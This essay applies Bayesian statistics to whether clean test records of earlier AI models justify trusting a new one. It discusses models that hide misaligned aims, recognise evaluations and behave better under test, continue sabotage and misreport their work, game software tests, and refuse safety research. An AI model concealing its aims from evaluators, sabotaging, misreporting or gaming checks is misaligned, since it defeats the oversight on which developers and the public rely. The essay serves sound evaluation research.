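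The result would get odder with more clean runs, as the weight on the component for a model that hides its behavior would reach 12 percent after 1,000 and 98 percent after 10,000. A model with the family's propensity would take about ten unauthorized actions in 10,000 runs. But the developer may have fixed the problem. If the analyst adds a component for an improved model whose rate is close to zero, it predicts the clean record just as well as the component for a model that hides its behavior. The ratio between those two weights then stays where the analyst set it, however many clean runs there are.

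It helps to separate two rates that the earlier calculations treated as one. Let θ_T be the model's rate of unauthorized action in tests and θ_U its rate in real use. If the test results depend only on θ_T, then

*p*(θ_U | tests) = ∫ *p*(θ_U | θ_T) *p*(θ_T | tests) dθ_T.

Test results change only the second factor in the integral, which describes conduct in tests (θ_T). The first factor, which describes how conduct in use relates to conduct in tests, remains whatever the analyst assumed. Choosing a normal, Cauchy or mixture prior on θ_T affects the estimate of θ_T, but it doesn't determine the first factor.

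An analyst's prior assumption about whether a model is deceptive can affect the risk estimate more than the test data. Suppose a deceptive model would pass every test but take unauthorized actions in 3 percent of real runs. After 100 clean test runs, the analyst estimates that the model will take unauthorized actions in 0.26 percent of real runs. Nearly two-thirds of that estimate comes from the 5.5 percent probability that the model is deceptive, which the tests have hardly changed. To improve the estimate, the analyst needs evidence whose probability differs between an honest model and a deceptive one.

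### What experiments show about evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize tests. A common measure is AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript of real use. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues asked nine models to identify which of 1,000 transcripts, drawn from 61 datasets, came from tests. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic transcripts, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task. Human reviewers scored 0.81 on chats and 0.996 on agentic transcripts. All the models guessed "test" too often. Such errors would do little to hinder a cautious deceptive model, which would behave well with some real users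 but could still misbehave only when sure that nobody was testing it.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with newer material and 12 models. They used 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and chose up to five questions for each model that best brought out its ability to tell the two apart. Scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model scored highest in each of the three closed-source families, and OpenAI's scores rose from 0.78 to 0.80 to 0.83. The Anthropic series starts with Haiku, a small model, and ends with Opus, a large one, so part of its increase from 0.76 to 0.89 may reflect size. Li and colleagues asked the models directly whether each transcript was a test, so they treat the results as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted, provided that the models answer honestly.

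Some of models' ability to tell tests from real use is only sensitivity to formatting. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 models with publicly downloadable weights and found a best score of 0.714 on ordinary transcripts. They then used 5,733 prompts in which a casual message could come from a test and a benchmark-style question could come from real use. The best score fell to 0.622, and some models that had done well dropped to chance. A model that recognizes tests only by their formatting would mistake a casually written test for real use.

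Models may also recognize a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six open models and found an internal signal in each that separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. But at least 93.9 percent of each model's responses to test prompts didn't mention being tested, and the internal signal barely predicted which responses would. Counting explicit remarks can therefore miss most recognition, though the internal signal may partly track formatting too.

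Trends in how often models say they are being tested are hard to interpret. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found such remarks in 16 percent of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have recognized fewer tests, or may just have commented on fewer of them. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra and similar results on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz takes the similar scores as a sign that alignment has worsened, since he expects the tests to become more misleading over time. His inference is sound if recognizing tests makes models behave better in them, but experiments have produced conflicting results on whether it does.

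Good behavior in tests may not predict future conduct if a model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo trained two models to follow a written rule against covert action and tested them in more than 180 environments. According to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini. But The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that covert actions increased when the researchers removed remarks about being in a test from the models' reasoning, and decreased when they added such remarks. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect better conduct only in tests.

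Anthropic ran a similar check on Claude Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing the internal signals linked to recognizing artificial situations. Misbehavior increased in some cases, but Transformer reports that the model remained at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models. This is stronger evidence than another good test result would be, because a model that behaved well only when it recognized a test should have become much worse.

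*Value Leakage* (2026) measured how much models' own values biased their answers to a betting task. Telling models that the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the bias. The paper argues that the models were probably not assuming this already, because telling them would then have made no difference. Evidently, some tests can still show how models behave when they don't assume they are being evaluated.

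Other results point in the opposite direction. In November 2026, two OpenAI researchers tested whether six models respected warnings, then compared the results with the models' conduct in similar cases from real coding sessions. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), all six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. They mentioned being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test cases and in 4.6 to 23.5 percent of real ones. Their conduct seems to have depended on what they thought the test measured. They respected the warning 61.3 percent of the time when they guessed correctly, but only 22.8 percent of the time when they thought the goal was to resist malicious instructions.

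The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, and the comparison covered only six models, but the result is still evidence against the idea that recognizing a test always improves a model's score. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models with better test scores also tended to behave better in real use, so a good test record was still informative for comparing these models on this behavior. Making tests more realistic doesn't always uncover more misbehavior either. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) found that it uncovered more in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 but less in GPT-5.5.

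AISI's latest results on sabotage are closer to the uninformative record in the calculation. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* tested four Claude models in scenarios where they worked as research agents inside an AI company. The full set contained 297 scenarios. None of the models sabotaged the research on its own initiative, but all of them could reliably distinguish the scenarios from real use when asked. In AISI's earlier work, models couldn't reliably recognize the simulated environment when it contained ordinary coding tasks, but they could still recognize the tasks designed to test alignment. This suggests why the problem is hard to fix. A test of whether a model resists temptation has to include something tempting, which may be enough to reveal that it is a test.

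AISI added a test in which each model took over a sabotage attempt that another model had begun. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for Opus 4.6, 4 percent for Sonnet 4.6 and never for Opus 4.7. When the earlier steps included reasoning about sabotage, Mythos Preview's account of its work didn't match its reasoning in 65 percent of the cases in which it continued, compared with 5 to 8 percent for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Shrinking the 65 percent toward their figures would have hidden most of the difference. AISI doesn't know what caused the difference, or whether models that continue sabotage are more likely to start it.

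There is strong evidence that models recognize tests and fairly strong evidence that this changes their behavior, but much less evidence that any model has used it to hide settled bad aims. Anthropic suspects a milder explanation for Sonnet 4.5, which is that recognizing a test reminds the model of its principles. That would still make the test record too favorable. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that the company now thinks its models may recognize tests more consistently than researchers believe.

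### Would less capable models fail visibly first?

One reply to the threshold argument is that models are unlikely to go from hopeless to perfect at concealment in a single release. Some would probably try to hide their aims and fail, which would warn the developer. If nobody has seen such failures, the model family is probably safe.

The calculation partly supports this reply. Suppose three predecessors would have shared any bad aims, and that with such aims they would have kept clean records with probabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 as their concealment improved. The chance of all three staying clean despite bad aims is then 2.8 percent, so three clean records lower the probability of bad aims in the family from 10 to 0.3 percent. With 80 percent confidence in continuity, however, the probability that the new model has bad aims falls only from 2.9 to 2.2 percent. A record of partly capable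 models is good evidence against aims that the whole family shares, but it provides little evidence about aims that first appear with a new training method.

Developers also train their models to stop the failures they see, which can make later clean records ambiguous. In the OpenAI and Apollo study, researchers gave a model a hidden goal of sabotaging a hypothetical "GPT-5". Later training suppressed the goal, but adversarial prompts brought the sabotage back. When a model family stops showing the expected warning signs, the developer may therefore have removed the cause or only the signs.

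The reply also assumes that abilities grow smoothly, which researchers have debated. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many apparent jumps in ability came from scoring methods that gave no credit for partly correct answers. If a model must get ten steps right and has an independent chance *p* of getting each one right, its chance of complete success is *p*¹⁰, which stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly, even when *p* rises steadily. With partial credit, much of the apparent jump disappeared.

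That explanation is reassuring about forecasting abilities but much less so about clean records, because a clean record is also all or nothing. A model with bad aims has to hide them in every test to keep one. Suppose there are ten independent tests and the analyst again starts with a 10 percent chance that the model has bad aims.

| Chance of concealment in each test | Chance of a clean record | Chance of bad aims after a clean record |
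|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 80% | 11% | 1.2% |
| 99% | 90% | 9.1% |

From the top row to the bottom, the model's ability to hide its aims in a single test roughly doubles, while a clean record goes from nearly conclusive to nearly worthless as evidence. Smooth progress in this ability can therefore make a clean record lose its value fairly abruptly. A developer that tracked success in each test separately would notice the change approaching, but one that counted only clean records might not.

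More recent work has measured how models' recognition of evaluations grows. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that the internal signal followed a power law in model size across four families, which would make it possible to forecast. Nayan and colleagues measured models' answers instead and found only a weak relationship with size, with AUROC rising about 0.07 for every tenfold increase. Within a family, training to follow instructions added between 0.05 and 0.17. On their trend, matching the largest of those gains through size alone would take a more than 200-fold increase.

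Neither study found a sudden jump at a particular size, which supports the case for gradual growth. But a developer can change its training between releases without making the model much larger, and the change may affect recognition even if the developer didn't intend it to. Li and colleagues cite *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) as showing that o3 came to reason about grading and oversight purely from training aimed at capabilities.

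### Making the weight depend on the capability jump

If concealment depends on ability, the weight on a break shouldn't be the same for every release. One simple approach is to let its odds rise with Δ, the increase in the relevant ability over the most capable predecessor:

*w*/(1 − *w*) = exp(α + βΔ).

The constant α sets the weight for a release with no increase, and β sets how quickly the weight grows. The table assumes that a typical increase gives a weight of 5 percent and that each further increase of the same size triples the odds. The last column uses the threshold calculation for a new model above the threshold, with *c* = 1 − *w*.

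| Increase in relevant ability | Weight on a break | Chance of bad aims after clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | 5% | 1.5% |
| Twice typical | 14% | 2.3% |
| Three times typical | 32% | 4.0% |

A formula like this at least prevents a developer from giving the old record the same weight after a major advance as after a minor update. But it doesn't make the tests more informative. If a model that conceals its behavior would pass them all, the results barely change the weight the formula set. A break from past behavior can also be an improvement. In AISI's continuation test, Opus 4.7 behaved better than related models.

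A general capability measure is probably the wrong choice for Δ, because a model could get much better at mathematics without getting better at recognizing tests. Scores like *EvalDetectBench*'s would be more relevant. By that measure, Google's step from 0.76 to 0.87 was almost four times OpenAI's latest step from 0.80 to 0.83. But Li and colleagues also found that a poorly chosen set of questions can understate a model's score by up to 0.08, more than OpenAI's step. Concealment and the ability to find shortcuts would each need a separate measure.

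To estimate β, a developer could compare each release's conduct in tests with its conduct in similar real cases, and check whether the relationship changes more after larger jumps. OpenAI's comparison of six models is a start, but a single model family has too few releases for this, so developers would learn much more by pooling their results. They could also train models of different abilities to have a known bad aim, then ask testers to find these models without being told which they are. The share of models with the bad aim that passed would estimate the probability of a clean record at each level of ability, which is the most important input to the threshold calculation. Deliberately implanted aims may be easier or harder to find than ones that arise by accident.

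Records of past releases are also biased because an undetected break is counted as a release that behaved like its predecessors. If undetected breaks are more common among the most capable models, the estimate of β will be too low.

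## How much evidence about the new model is enough to overrule the family record?

In the running example, three unauthorized actions in 100 runs are enough to overrule the family record, provided that the analyst checks whether the new runs are consistent with that record before combining them. If the analyst pools them without checking, then with the Beta(10, 9990) prior, the new model would have to keep taking unauthorized actions in 3 percent of runs for about 4,500 runs, or 135 actions, before its estimated rate reached the developer's 1 percent threshold.

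Good behavior is harder to establish. A hundred runs with no unauthorized action rule out only rates above about 3 percent.

### Checking for a conflict before pooling

In *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980), the statistician George Box divided a Bayesian analysis into a predictive part, which lets the analyst criticize the assumptions, and a posterior part, which gives the estimate. According to *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism* (Bailey and Box, 1980), an analyst should use the posterior only if the predictive check has not discredited the model.

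Evans and Moshonov (2006), in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, apply this idea to the prior alone. The analyst works out how probable each possible result was under the prior, then adds up the probabilities of all results no more probable than the observed one. A very small total indicates a prior-data conflict. For *t* occurrences in *n* runs and a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior, the probability of each result is

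*m*(*t*) = C(*n*, *t*) × B(*a* + *t*, *b* + *n* − *t*) / B(*a*, *b*),

where C(*n*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* runs out of *n*, and B is the beta function. In one of their examples, the prior is Beta(5, 20), which strongly favors rates below one half. Nine successes in ten trials give a total of about 0.0001, a clear conflict, while one success gives 0.74.

In the running example, a higher count is always less probable than a lower one, so the total is the chance of seeing at least as many unauthorized actions as the testers saw. The table gives this chance for the three weights of the family record that produced very different pooled estimates earlier.

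| Unauthorized actions in 100 runs | Record worth 10,000 runs | Record worth 1,000 runs | Record worth 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 9.5% | 9.1% | 6.7% |
| 2 or more | 0.5% | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| 3 or more | 0.02% | 0.07% | 0.7% |

The check depends much less on the between-model spread than the pooled estimate does, because 3 actions are surprising under all three priors. Under any prior with a mean of 0.1 percent, the probability of 3 or more actions in 100 runs is at most 3.3 percent, because the expected count is 0.1 and the chance of reaching 3 can't exceed a third of that.

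A flat prior never conflicts with a count, because it makes every count equally probable. An analyst could therefore avoid every conflict warning by choosing a vague enough prior, though such a prior would also do little to mask the new model's behavior.

Evans and Moshonov advise first checking that the data fit the sampling model, which is the assumption about how the propensity produces the counts. For an AI model, this includes checking that the test environment worked and the grader counted correctly. They also argue that a prior should be checked even if it reflects someone's sincere beliefs, because other people will use the results and should know if the data contradict those beliefs. This seems especially important when a developer supplies the prior and a regulator or customer relies on the conclusion.

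A conflict between the prior and the new data doesn't always matter. With enough runs, the check would detect that a new model's rate was 0.2 percent instead of 0.1 percent, but both rates are well below the developer's threshold. With enough data, even a wrong prior loses its influence on the estimate.

Statisticians disagree about the details of these checks. *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences* (2016) objects that the result of Evans and Moshonov's check can depend on how the analyst expresses the same data, which is a problem for continuous scores but not for counts. *The Measurement of Statistical Evidence as the Basis for Statistical Reasoning* (2019) concludes that there is no definitive method, but suggests replacing a conflicting prior with progressively weaker ones until the conflict disappears. It argues that the final prior doesn't strictly depend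 on the data, but the point at which the analyst stops does. A mixture prior avoids that problem because the analyst commits to the alternative in advance.

The check can also miss a real change. If 2 or more actions in 100 runs count as a conflict, the check detects a true rate of 3 percent about 81 percent of the time, but a true rate of 1 percent only 26 percent of the time. Increasing the number of runs to 1,000 and the threshold to 5 actions keeps the false-alarm rate about the same and raises the chance of detecting the 1 percent rate to 97 percent.

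### Why the new model must stay out of the fit

If the analyst includes an unusual model's results when estimating the family's mean and spread, the model can look less unusual than it is. *Identifying outliers in Bayesian hierarchical models* (Marshall and Spiegelhalter, 2007) shows how large this effect can be, using data from a British public inquiry into children's heart surgery in Bristol. Between 1991 and 1995, 41 of 143 operations on infants at the Bristol hospital (29 percent) ended in death, compared with 11 percent at the other 11 hospitals combined.

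Three tests of whether Bristol belonged with the other hospitals gave different results. When Bristol's deaths were predicted from the other hospitals alone, the chance of a result that bad was about 0.002. Including Bristol when estimating the group's mean and spread raised the chance to 0.024. The third test, a posterior predictive check, predicted Bristol's deaths from its own pooled estimate. It gave 0.23, high enough to make Bristol look unremarkable, because Bristol's own deaths had already raised the estimate being tested.

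The same thing can happen in the running example. Suppose the analyst again adds the new model's 3 percent to the rates of five predecessors, then uses a Beta prior with the mean and spread of all six. Under that prior, the probability of 3 or more actions is about 7 percent, up from 0.02 percent when the prior excludes the new model. The conflict between the prior and the new model's result disappears, though the calculation is crude because it ignores test noise.

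Marshall and Spiegelhalter also repeated the Bristol analysis with about a tenth of the data. The death rate was almost the same, at four deaths in 14 operations, but the chance of a result that bad rose to 0.056, even with Bristol left out of the fit. Leaving a new model out of the fit likewise prevents it from hiding its own difference, but the analyst still needs enough runs to detect that difference.

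Running many checks produces false alarms. Marshall and Spiegelhalter suggest multiplying each small probability by the number of checks, or controlling the expected share of alarms that are false. If a developer checks 50 behaviors, multiplying raises the 0.5 percent probability for 2 actions to an unremarkable 25 percent, but 3 actions still stand out.

### What a clean record can rule out

If a model's true rate of a behavior is *p*, the chance of no occurrences in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 5 percent when *p* is approximately 3/*n*. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand popularized this "rule of three" in a 1983 medical paper. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who reported operations on more than 30 patients with no deaths.

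By this rule, an evaluator who ignores the predecessors needs about 300 clean runs to rule out a rate above 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, and about 3,000 to rule out a rate above the family's 0.1 percent.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, object that the rule of three discards useful information. Their example closely resembles the problem of a new AI model. A dye that radiologists have used for years causes a serious reaction in 15 of 10,000 patients. A new dye has caused none in 167 patients. The rule puts the new dye's rate below 1.8 percent, which is twelve times the old rate. With a prior centered on the old dye's rate, but given the weight of only 28 patients, the upper limit falls to 0.11 percent.

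Although the prior is worth so few patients, much of the reassurance comes from its shape. Before anyone has tried the new dye, the prior puts about 80 percent of its probability on rates below 1 in 10,000, far lower than the old dye's rate. Winkler and colleagues are right that a flat prior is unrealistic here, but choosing a more realistic one requires deciding how closely the new dye resembles the old one.

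They also show that using a cautious upper limit in a later calculation can understate a risk. A blood test for a rare disorder had produced no false positives in about 13,000 newborns when one author's daughter tested positive. Using the rule of three's upper limit for the false-positive rate put her chance of having the disorder at 1.8 percent, while using their best estimate of that rate put it at 5.3 percent. An AI developer could make the same mistake with a monitor that has never raised a false alarm. If staff assume the highest plausible false-alarm rate, they will take its first warning about a new model less seriously than they should.

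### How far clean results change the odds

An upper limit doesn't tell the analyst how strongly a clean record favors one rate over another. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this with a likelihood ratio. Red-team evaluations are tests in which people or programs try to make a model misbehave. If *p*₁ is a worrying rate and *p*₀ an acceptable one, *n* clean prompts multiply the odds of the worrying rate by

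[(1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)]ⁿ.

An evaluator deciding between harm rates of 1 percent and 0.5 percent needs 138 clean prompts to halve the odds of the higher rate and 915 to reduce them a hundredfold. If both rates are ten times lower, 520 clean prompts reduce the odds by only 23 percent. Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the most that a single result can change the odds with a given testing budget. If the rates are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 200,000, even 100,000 clean prompts can't halve the odds of the higher rate.

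The paper is a preprint. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company that could benefit from the paper's conclusion that skilled attacks can be worth more than large benchmarks, but the arithmetic is easy to check.

In the running example, 100 clean runs would be strong evidence against a thirtyfold increase, because they would divide the odds of a 3 percent rate, relative to the family's 0.1 percent, by about 19. They would be almost no evidence against a doubling, because they would reduce the odds of a 0.2 percent rate, relative to the same 0.1 percent, by only a tenth.

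A single failure isn't always strong evidence of a higher failure rate. If the two candidate rates are 1 percent and 0.5 percent, one harmful answer in 520 prompts favors the lower rate by a factor of about seven, because the higher rate would be expected to produce about five.

These calculations all assume independent trials, but prompts in a benchmark often come from a few templates, so a model that handles one version well will probably handle the others well. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 10 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 100 prompts provide about as much information as 53 independent ones.

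Dependence can also weaken the evidence from bad results. If all 3 unauthorized actions came from variants of a single scenario, they might count as little more than one observation. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* warns that agents that keep memory or use tools across tasks violate the independence assumption, and recommends a different kind of statistical model for such agents.

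What counts as a trial also matters. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 test prompts had produced a response from Claude 2 that was worse than a standard refusal. Its testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, so the figure is a rate per prompt. Kaur notes that readers can't work out the rate per response, which is what users would experience.

### Tests that separate the explanations

Kaur's formula works for any test if *p*₁ is the chance that the test flags an unsafe model and *p*₀ is the chance that it flags a safe one. If a test flags 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones, one clean result cuts the odds that a model is unsafe by a factor of nine. The same reduction takes about 4,400 clean prompts in a comparison between rates of 0.1 and 0.05 percent.

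An evaluator needs to know how often a test flags unsafe models and how often it flags safe ones. If it flags 90 percent of unsafe models but also 85 percent of safe ones, five clean results lower the odds that a model is unsafe less than one clean result from a test that catches as many unsafe models but flags few safe ones. To estimate the first rate, testers can use a positive control, a model they know has the behavior. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often the tests expose them.

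Clever prompting can't expose a model that would pass every behavioral test. Evidence about its internals or training could help if that evidence would be different for an honest model. Kaur leaves open how to calculate an evidential ceiling for such evidence.

A developer could also use a detector that looks for internal signs of concealment. Suppose, using invented rates, that it flags 80 percent of models with a deliberately implanted hidden aim and 10 percent of models without one. If it did not flag the new model, the odds of a hidden aim would be multiplied by 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. That would lower a 5.5 percent probability to about 1.3 percent, and no number of clean behavioral tests could lower it that far. But a developer that measured the detector's actual rates on its earlier models would again be assuming that the new model resembles them.

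Training records could help explain a higher rate. Staff could look for training tasks that rewarded the model for using a password without permission, or test copies of the model saved at different stages of training to find when the rate rose. They could also retrain an old model with only the suspect part of the new method. If the old model then began taking unauthorized actions, that would be much better evidence of a lasting change than another hundred runs of the same test.

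### When to restrict a model

Statistical evidence doesn't determine how much risk to accept. Let *P* be the probability, after testing, that the new model has broken with its family. Let *D* be the cost of needlessly restricting an ordinary model and *H* the cost of the harm if the developer releases one that has broken with the family. The expected cost of release is *P* × *H*, and the expected cost of restriction is (1 − *P*) × *D*. Restriction is cheaper when

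*P*/(1 − *P*) > *D*/*H*, or equivalently *P* > *D*/(*D* + *H*).

Kaur derives the same rule. The limit is close to *D*/*H* if harm is much worse than delay, and exactly *D*/*H* if restriction causes a loss of *D* whether or not the model has changed.

Suppose missed harm is 20 times as bad as a needless delay. The developer should then restrict the model if the probability of a break exceeds 1/21, or 4.8 percent. With a starting weight *w* of 5 percent on the Beta(1, 99) component, 3 unauthorized actions raise that probability to 95 percent, far above the threshold. After 100 clean runs, the probability is 2.8 percent, and the developer can release the model.

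After 1 action, the probability is 13 percent and the developer should hold the model back. But if the next 200 runs were clean, the probability would fall to 4.3 percent, just below the limit.

A tipping-point analysis finds the assumption at which the decision changes. The next table gives the starting weight *w* above which the developer should restrict the model. The first three columns of weights use Beta(1, 99) for a break, and the last uses the flat component.

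| Unauthorized actions in 100 runs | Harm costs 5 times delay | Harm costs 20 times delay | Harm costs 100 times delay | Harm costs 20 times delay, flat component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 8.3% | 1.8% | 82% |
| 1 | 6.7% | 1.8% | 0.36% | 31% |
| 2 | 0.76% | 0.19% | 0.04% | 2.4% |
| 3 | 0.06% | 0.015% | 0.003% | 0.10% |

With 3 actions, people who disagree widely about the chance of a break and about how bad harm is compared with delay should still reach the same decision. If harm is 20 times as bad as delay, release is justified only for someone who believed beforehand that fewer than 1 in 6,700 releases break with their family. With 1 action, the decision depends on the starting weight, how bad harm is compared with delay, and the choice of component, so the developer has good reason to run more tests before deciding.

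The rule is too strict in treating every break as harmful, since a break can be mild or even an improvement. After 100 clean runs, only about one-seventh of the Beta(1, 99) component's remaining probability lies above the 1 percent threshold. If only rates above that threshold cause the harm, the tipping point for a clean record rises from 1.8 to about 13 percent in the column where harm is rated 100 times as bad as delay. An evaluator should define the harmful outcome before applying the rule, and for a clean record that definition may matter more than the exact value of *w*.

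The choice of *D* and *H* also depends on whose losses count. A developer bears most of the losses from a delay, while its users and other people may suffer much of the harm. A developer that counts only its own losses will therefore tend to set the limit too high.

### The cost of pooling too little

Evaluators who ignore the family record will delay many ordinary models. The next table compares four rules for a test of 100 runs. It assumes that 5 percent of releases take unauthorized actions at a true rate of 3 percent and that the rest follow the family prior. The last two columns give the expected loss per 100 releases, with each needless delay counted as a loss of 1.

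| Rule | Ordinary models delayed | Changed models missed | Cost if harm is 5 times delay | Cost if harm is 20 times delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict after 1 or more actions | 9.5% | 5% | 10 | 14 |
| Restrict after 2 or more | 0.5% | 19% | 5 | 20 |
| Restrict after 3 or more | 0.02% | 42% | 10 | 42 |
| Never restrict | 0% | 100% | 25 | 100 |

The first rule has the same effect as judging the new model on its own data with a flat prior and a 1 percent threshold. It is the best of the four if harm is 20 times as bad as delay, but its loss is about twice that of the second rule if harm is only 5 times as bad. The last rule, which results from using the strong family prior alone, has the highest loss in both cases.

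These figures are for one behavior. If a developer tests 50 behaviors separately and restricts a model after one occurrence of any of them, a model that shows every behavior at the family's old rate has about a 99 percent chance of being delayed needlessly. Waiting for 2 occurrences of the same behavior reduces that to 22 percent. Delays can also reduce safety if the new model would have replaced a worse one.

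The family record also reduces the number of clean prompts a developer needs. Kaur describes a regulator who initially considers harm rates of 1 and 0.5 percent equally likely and regards an unsafe release as 100 times as bad as a delay. That regulator needs 915 clean prompts to approve a release. If a relevant family record lowered the starting probability of the 1 percent rate to 5 percent, 330 would be enough. But if that probability should have been 20 percent, the regulator would need 639 and would have stopped testing after about half of them.

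## How do AI developers and their reviewers use the record of earlier models?

Developers mostly argue from earlier models in words rather than with a statistical model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published an especially detailed continuity argument, which holds that a new model is probably safe because similar earlier models were. The argument works like a prior, but Anthropic gives no figure for the between-model spread τ or for the probability *w* that a new model departs from its family's pattern, so any version of the argument in those terms is an outside interpretation. OpenAI and Google also compare new models with old ones, but more as a baseline for test scores.

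### From the pilot report to Claude Opus 4.6

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the models the company had deployed by summer 2025. It found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that a model's own misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic finished the main draft on August 20 and published the report on October 28. The report covered Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 but left out two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

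The pilot's main claims were about Opus 4, which Anthropic considered unreliable at long, complex tasks, unable to hide its reasoning dependably, and unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. To the extent that its conclusion about Opus 4.1 relied on tests of Opus 4, the company was pooling the two models almost completely. It gave the same evidence no formal weight in assessing Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. This was cautious, but it meant the report was already out of date for the company's newest models when it appeared.

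In February 2026, Anthropic moved the record of its earlier models to the start of its risk argument, in the *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6. The report defines sabotage as a model's use of its access inside an organization to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of a future catastrophe. The first of its four main claims, under the heading "Prior expectations", is that any model trained with the company's current methods in the near future is relatively unlikely to have dangerous coherent misaligned goals, meaning harmful aims that it pursues consistently across many situations. The second claim is that tests of Opus 4.6 found no such goals, and the third is that the model almost certainly couldn't have hidden them from those tests. The fourth is that the model has limited ability to reason out of sight and carry out long plans.

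This order resembles a Bayesian analysis, with a prior first, then the new data, then an argument that the data are trustworthy. Anthropic says none of the claims would be enough on its own.

Anthropic's earlier models have been used widely, including in fairly high-stakes work. If any of them had been coherently pursuing misaligned goals, Anthropic would have expected to see warning signs, and it saw none. It concludes that its training tends to produce models without such goals. Because Claude Opus 4.6 resembled Claude Opus 4.5 in training and capability, Anthropic thought a dramatic change in alignment was unlikely, and expected that it would have caught a smaller one.

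Two further arguments support the first claim. One is that the training tasks gave the model little reason to seek power. The other is that Anthropic's researchers had tried to create misaligned models and found it hard to produce subtle or coherent misalignment with small changes to normal training. In one study they used heavy-handed methods to implant a hidden objective, then needed intensive extra training to stop the model from readily confessing it.

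Anthropic also says that this argument cannot show in advance that all its future models will be safe, because it depends on experience with a model that had similar training, was not dramatically less capable, and showed no significant warning signs under close scrutiny. It adds that someone could change a model's alignment by corrupting the training data, even if the developer changed nothing else. In a mixture prior, *w* should therefore stay above zero even for a minor update.

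Anthropic's company-wide *Risk Report* (2026), also from February, contains the same claim about earlier models and the same rating for sabotage, "very low but not negligible". It was the first in a series that the company expected to publish every three to six months, and the next model to test the argument arrived two months later.

### How much is the quiet record worth?

A lack of warning signs counts as evidence only if someone would have noticed them. Anthropic describes automated monitoring of most internal use of Claude Code, its programming tool, and reports from employees and outside users. It also estimates that, at any time, the equivalent of dozens of full-time researchers are studying its deployed models in ways at least roughly aimed at finding serious misalignment. It cites, as rough indicators, more than 1,000 citations in 2025 for the main paper on its alignment method and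 more than 900 LessWrong posts mentioning Claude, though it says both numbers overstate the relevant work. Anthropic can see much less of what its models do inside governments.

According to Anthropic, the less serious problems that appeared after release had generally appeared in its own tests too. One example is Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to write code that passed a software test without solving the underlying problem. This is the best evidence in this section because it directly compares behavior in tests with behavior in use.

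Anthropic names one near-exception, the refusals to help with safety research that the UK AI Security Institute found in Opus 4.5. It points out that its outside testing program caught the refusals before release, and that they are rare in ordinary use and easy to get around. This is a fair defense of outside testing, but Anthropic's own testers missed the refusals in Opus 4.5, the predecessor on which the Opus 4.6 argument most depends.

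All these comparisons concern behaviors that models made little effort to hide. Anthropic accepts that a misaligned model could decide it can't risk being caught and do nothing suspicious for many months, so a lack of suspicious behavior would not be enough to show that a model is aligned. It considers such concealment very unlikely without some earlier, clumsier failures. As support, it notes that Opus 4.5 was not very subtle when testers got it to scheme.

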